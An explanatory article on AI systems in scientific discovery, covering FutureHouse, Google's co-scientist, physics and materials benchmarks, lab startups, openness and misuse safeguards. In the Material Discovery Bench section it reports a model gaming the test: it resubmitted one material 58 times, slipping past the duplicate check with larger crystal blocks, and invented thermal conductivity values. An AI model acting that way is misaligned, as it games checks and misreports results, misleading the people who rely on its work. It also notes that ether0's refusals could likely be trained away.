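FutureHouse had already tested an AI scientist's ideas in a laboratory with Robin, the predecessor of Kosmos. In *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) describes how the system proposed existing drugs as treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People tested the drugs on retinal cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed the next experiments. According to FutureHouse, the best-known candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. It still needs animal and clinical tests for the new use.

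This was a closed loop with people in place of the robots. Robin ran on other companies' models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, as Nature Asia reported when the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

*Nature* published Google's paper on its AI co-scientist the same day. A scientist gives the co-scientist a goal in ordinary language, and agents built on Google's Gemini models search the literature and generate hypotheses. Other agents criticise the hypotheses, which then compete in pairs. Simulated debates decide many of the contests. The winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a hypothesis rated 200 points above its rival should win about three contests in four. Further agents combine and rewrite the leading hypotheses, which then go back into the tournament.

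The rating measures which ideas a language model prefers, so one idea would rank first even if all of them were wrong. Google therefore had to test some in a laboratory. It asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of the suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish at doses that doctors could plausibly use. This shows that the co-scientist can produce a shortlist worth testing, but the drugs may not help patients, as many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish don't.

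In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would open its own automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, where Gemini would direct robots to make and test hundreds of materials a day. It is unclear whether the laboratory is running yet. The plan is a notable concession to Lila and Periodic's view, because DeepMind already had GNoME, probably the best-known software for predicting new materials, and still decided that it needed to make some. DeepMind made no similar announcement for biology, where its software can draw on far better public data.

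### OpenAI, Anthropic and problems that need no experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly offer scientists the same agents they sell to programmers, Codex and Claude Code. Anthropic also offers Claude Science. *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, Moran's article on a Stanford University research assistant, lists it as a related system.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs automated laboratories, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell to 40 per cent below the best previous result. The project covered one protein and a test that robots can run in bulk, so it is weak evidence about slower experiments. But it shows that a company can run a closed loop without owning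 the robots.

General models are strongest in research that doesn't require robots. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex without hints, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.33. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

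Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. The experts then rechecked those solutions and found mistakes in them.

Both models also solved 46 problems with web search turned off, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. If the same is true in biology, special agents for searching papers may matter less than they did when FutureHouse began building them.

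Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to need a new answer, so solving one of these problems would not be a breakthrough. The contributors had already chosen a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are poor at choosing questions and at changing direction when a question proves too hard, though they can't quantify this.

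Physics problems like these also have a verifiable reward that takes little effort to compute. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that a biomedical test is slow and may only partly answer the question. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This is similar to the record Fedus wants at Periodic, but it could in principle cover experiments in laboratories run by many different people.

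### Five hundred materials and one recipe

The software runs into trouble sooner with materials. In Discovered Materials' 2026 test, *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for a new insulator for computer chips. Chipmakers want to stack memory on top of processors, which would save energy, but the insulating layers trap heat. The models had to find a stable, reasonably strong material that conducts heat well and has a low dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field).

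All seven models succeeded computationally, and together they produced over 500 previously unknown candidate materials. They also had to write a recipe for each material, and the only plausible one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had submitted 80 new materials. Of its other 79 recipes, 65 had critical flaws and 14 were worth an attempt but unlikely to work. Claude Opus 5 submitted 222 materials, but none of its recipes was plausible and some would have been dangerous to try.

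Some of the models also cheated. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, getting past the duplicate check by describing larger and larger blocks of the same crystal. In another, it made up thermal conductivity values. A laboratory would eventually catch such cheating, but so would a better duplicate check and a simulation.

The result fits Fedus's complaint that papers leave out how people made a material, but it doesn't prove that the recipes fail. Another language model graded them using criteria written by human experts, and its grades were checked against the experts' own. Nobody had tried the 500 recipes, and even the plausible one had not yet produced a material. Discovered Materials has its own laboratory and an interest in showing that computation isn't enough. The models are also older than the ones in the physics test. A model that can't write a recipe needs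 data on recipes, which a software company might get from a partner.

### Kevin Weil's laboratory

Weil, who led science at OpenAI until April 2026, has decided to collect the data himself. In October he launched Warp Sciences with at least two co-founders, and the company is building an automated chemistry laboratory in the United States. Stanciuc reports that it has raised $215 million at a post-money valuation of $865 million, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners.

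Warp won't look for new drugs. Once researchers have a promising molecule, they usually need hundreds or thousands of variants of it to find one that works better and has fewer side effects, and Warp plans to make them. Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves, so that its models can learn from what they do with their hands. (Periodic's scientists, who disliked their GoPros, might have some advice.)

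Weil wants a laboratory for much the same reason as Fedus: "The models need to see that data." His opinion is worth considering because he has seen what a leading general model can do for scientists, but he also has a laboratory to fund. OpenAI may not agree with him, and its work with Ginkgo suggests that it would rather rent a laboratory. Much of Warp's appeal to customers has little to do with AI. Drug companies have long sent this chemistry to Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec, which are cheaper and faster, but some now worry about sharing sensitive data with them. An American laboratory with good robots could win that business even if its models never learned much from the gloves.

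## How open each effort is, and how outside observers judge the results

Most of these organisations are only partly open. Anyone can pay to run Kosmos and check its output, but outsiders can't examine the failed experiments that Lila's models learn from. In the table, "none known" means the organisation doesn't appear to have announced a release.

| Organisation | Papers with methods | Code | Open weights | Experimental data, including negative results | Public access | Who owns discoveries |
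|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lila | Company reports and talks; no full CAR-T paper known | None known | None known | Private | Customers and partners | Varies; Amazon owns those from its programme |
| Periodic | Company posts about Neon | None known | None known | Private | Selected customers | Terms not public |
| FutureHouse | Yes, including Robin | PaperQA, Robin | ether0 | Some, with papers | Through Edison | No general policy known |
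| Edison | Technical report on Kosmos | Kosmos is closed | None known since the spinout | Customers' data stay private | Paid, with a free tier | Not stated at launch |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, for its main science systems | AlphaFold, part of GNoME | AlphaFold 2; AlphaFold 3 for academics on request | Mostly predictions, not experiments | AlphaFold database is free | Database users may profit from their results |
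| OpenAI | Some | Codex agent | General models only, not its best | Little | Free and paid | Users own outputs |
| Anthropic | Some | Some research tools | None | None known | Free and paid | Business customers own outputs |

### What outsiders can use

FutureHouse has released the most that another laboratory could build on. Anyone can download and change the code for PaperQA, its software that searches scientific papers and answers questions with citations. Edison Scientific's *Models* links to the paper and weights for ether0, FutureHouse's 24-billion-parameter chemistry model, which came out in June 2025, five months before Edison existed. Kosmos, which is newer and more commercially valuable, is closed, so users can check the citations in its reports but can't rebuild the system.

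FutureHouse's founders had a practical reason for the change. According to Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the agents, and the founders didn't want to spend charitable money on payment systems and customer support. They promised a generous free tier and planned to run both organisations for the time being, with strict controls against self-dealing. A difficult case would arise if FutureHouse used donations to develop a method whose publication would help Edison's competitors.

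Google DeepMind also became less open as its work got closer to drug design. It released AlphaFold 2's code and weights, and its database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures is free even for commercial use. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic, also predicts how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code, and hundreds of scientists protested. DeepMind released the code six months later, but it gives the weights only to academics who apply, and only for non-commercial use.

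Periodic has benefited from another company's openness. It built Neon on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026). Kimi solved 2.7 per cent of the FrontierXRD problems before Periodic trained it further, while Neon solved 55.3 per cent. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the laboratory's data.

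In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, 机器之心 reported. Some include proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians can verify those proofs without access to the model. A materials scientist checking a claim about a new crystal, however, needs at least the diffraction data and preferably a sample.

### Reasons for secrecy and openness

Lila's and Periodic's main asset is their data. A competitor can hire away a researcher or copy a published method fairly quickly, but would need months and a laboratory to repeat hundreds of thousands of measurements. Releasing a model trained on those measurements would also give away much of their value. Customers have secrets too. DeepTech深科技 reports that Periodic is helping a semiconductor manufacturer with chips that overheat, but Periodic hasn't disclosed the manufacturer's name.

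Somewhat awkwardly, these companies complain that journals don't publish negative results while keeping their own private. Lila and Periodic could both try the same recipe that doesn't work, and an academic group could then try it a third time. Secrecy makes sense for each company, but it preserves the gap in the literature that the founders say they need laboratories to fill.

Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Because Kosmos was commercially available, two outside researchers could test it, and they found that it had produced a false hypothesis. Nobody can run a similar test on Lila's mRNA models without Lila's cooperation.

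Scientists may also need to repeat an analysis years later, which is hard if a company has withdrawn the model. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives this as one reason for the US Department of Energy's interest in open weights. With open weights, a laboratory can keep a particular version, adapt it to a specialised field and run it on its own computers. Argonne adds that the laboratory would still need permissions, evaluations and audit logs.

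### Safeguards against misuse

The best public-interest argument for keeping some models and data closed is that an AI able to design a better drug might also help someone design a toxin, and an autonomous laboratory could make it.

Lila has hired people to work on AI safety. In its advertisement for a *Senior/ Principal Research Scientist, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences*, the company said the safety team's first job was to build a "bespoke safety strategy", so it presumably didn't have a complete one. It also advertised for someone to develop technical safeguards for work on computers and in the laboratory. One member of the team, David Peinador Veiga, leads tests of whether models have dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and materials science, and of how well the guardrails work, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Lila doesn't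 appear to have published the strategy or any results from these tests.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published much more. Each has a framework that describes dangerous capabilities and the protections it intends to apply when a model reaches them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological misuse because they couldn't rule out that their newest models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The companies set these policies themselves and can change them, but outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with what it promised.

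When FutureHouse released ether0, it explained that it had trained the model to refuse requests involving the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anyone with the weights could probably train the refusals away. FutureHouse argues that the structures of toxic compounds are generally known already, and that the model offers little help with the practical skills needed to make them. Rodriques and White discussed conflicts of interest when they launched Edison, but not misuse.

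Periodic doesn't seem to have published a misuse policy. Most superconductors and magnets are less worrying than viruses, but the company hopes to sell materials to defence customers, according to TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025).

Owning the laboratory could help with safety, because Lila can refuse to make a suspicious sequence, whereas a software company can't control what users do with a design once they have it. But someone has to recognise the sequence as suspicious, and computer checks can't fully predict what a new biological molecule will do. Testing a dangerous molecule in the laboratory also requires making it first.

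### Biohub's public alternative

Biohub, a nonprofit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, is trying to produce biological data on a large scale and share them. On 7 October 2026 it announced a $1.8 billion alliance with the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The partners aim to measure how cells of many types respond to drugs and other interventions, so that AI models can learn to predict those responses.

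The new money comes to much less than $1.8 billion. Biohub's total includes more than $500 million that the government had already spent on NIH datasets and $500 million that Biohub had pledged in April. The rest is a little over $500 million from the Department of Energy, spread over five years, and the $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta. The new money is still more than Lila's confirmed funding.

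The commercial funders of Biohub's AI biology push get a year of exclusive access to the data before it opens to everyone, according to *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026). "We have to have some incentive for commercial players", said Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science. A year is a long time in AI, and Isomorphic could use it to train drug design models before universities see the data. But other scientists, including Lila's, will be able to use the data afterward, which is much better for them than never getting it.

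Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the task exceeds what any single organisation can produce today. If he is right, that is a problem for Lila, which wants its own data to be its advantage. Public data could make Lila's general measurements of cells less valuable, though probably not its mRNA tests, which are more specific. The alliance is less of a threat to Periodic, because it will use the Department of Energy's autonomous laboratories for cell research and won't produce the furnace recipes that Periodic wants.

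### GNoME and the A-Lab

Two 2023 projects show what can go wrong when AI finds materials faster than people can check them. Periodic co-founder Cubuk co-led one and was an author on the other.

Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystals and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. In these calculations, a crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known compounds, with the same elements in the same overall proportions, has lower energy. An unstable crystal tends to turn into the lower-energy combination, if it forms at all. But the calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and neatly arranged atoms, and it doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

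Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the published list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). Many entries were slight variations on known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful.

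DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, according to the paper). This is good evidence that GNoME can recognise stable crystals, but 736 is about 0.2 per cent of the 380,000, and chemists tend to make the compounds that are easiest or most interesting. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a list of stable structures can be accurate without containing many useful materials.

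At the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine learning program analyzed the X-ray patterns. The team reported in *Nature* that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as novel.

Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each of the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was disorder. A predicted crystal might have magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regularly repeating positions, but in a real furnace the two metals may mix at random over the same positions, forming a compound that may already be known. The ordered version usually produces a few extra X-ray peaks,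 often faint ones. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. Some of the automated fits to the X-ray data were also so poor that a trained chemist would have rejected them.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and his team offered further analysis to support its claims. He accepted that a person could interpret the patterns better. The team later published a correction in *Nature* that counts 36 successes among 57 targets and replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title.

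The critics could find these problems only because both teams had published their data. If a company had kept the same results in a private database, the number 41 might have appeared in a funding announcement and gone unchallenged.

Outside checks matter especially for Periodic, because Neon does the job that the A-Lab's software did badly. A wrong reading would teach the AI that a recipe makes something it doesn't, which would misdirect the closed loop. DeepTech深科技 notes that Neon's results come only from Periodic's own tests. In the harder test, the complex samples with accepted answers contain about five compounds each, and outside crystallographers might disagree with some of those answers. Periodic could let them check by publishing the 134 patterns with its solutions, while keeping the rest of its data private.

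### How observers see the rush

Investors argue that laboratories will supply data that AI can't get anywhere else. Anjney Midha, who had money at stake, announced Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Periodic in September 2025 and wrote for the firm that AI models were "still terrible at physics, chemistry" and many applied fields. His claim is already out of date for theoretical physics, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. It holds up better for making materials, since models still struggle to write plausible recipes.

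Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025), a newsletter about deals, was more sceptical. It compared venture capital's billions for AI drug discovery to "fool's gold" and quoted the *Financial Times*, which had reported that companies had been trying for longer than the ten years an average drug takes, without a single approval. Von Maltzahn blamed the companies' reliance on existing data. But Flagship had itself invested heavily in AI drug discovery. Lila said its strategy complemented those investments, but Axios found this answer "not entirely convincing".

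It's hard to see how Lila's laboratories remove the whole problem, even if von Maltzahn is right about why the earlier companies disappointed. Many drugs do well in cells and animals but fail in patients, and running many more tests in cells may not prevent that. Similarly, materials that do well in the laboratory can fail in the factory. David Rotman, who visited Lila for *MIT Technology Review*, made this point about the field in *AI materials discovery now needs to move into the real world* (2025). Amazon, a customer, seems to agree, since it insists on real-world tests.

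Other journalists covered the competition for researchers and funding. Julie Bort's TechCrunch article, *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, described Periodic's "enormous" seed round, which began with a conversation between Fedus and Cubuk about seven months earlier. The *New York Times* reported that more than 20 researchers had left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI projects to join Periodic. At that point investors had little to judge except the founders' records, but Periodic can now show them Neon as well.

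Lila's phrase "scientific superintelligence" is also open to criticism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the word, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Lila applies it only to science, which is fair if the company keeps the word "scientific". But people still choose the problems that Lila's AI works on, so the AI is some way from surpassing them at the whole of science.

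Lila isn't the only organization to use "superintelligence" loosely. NIH (2026) announced its part in the Biohub alliance as an effort to build "SI-ready data", with SI standing for "Super Intelligence", while Biohub called the same data "AI-ready". If any model that predicts how cells respond counts as superintelligence, readers can learn very little from the word about how capable the model is. Lila seems to mean something stronger, since its safety advertisement seeks people to prepare for the risks of scientific superintelligence. Those risks give Lila as much reason to publish its safety team's plan as to hire the team.
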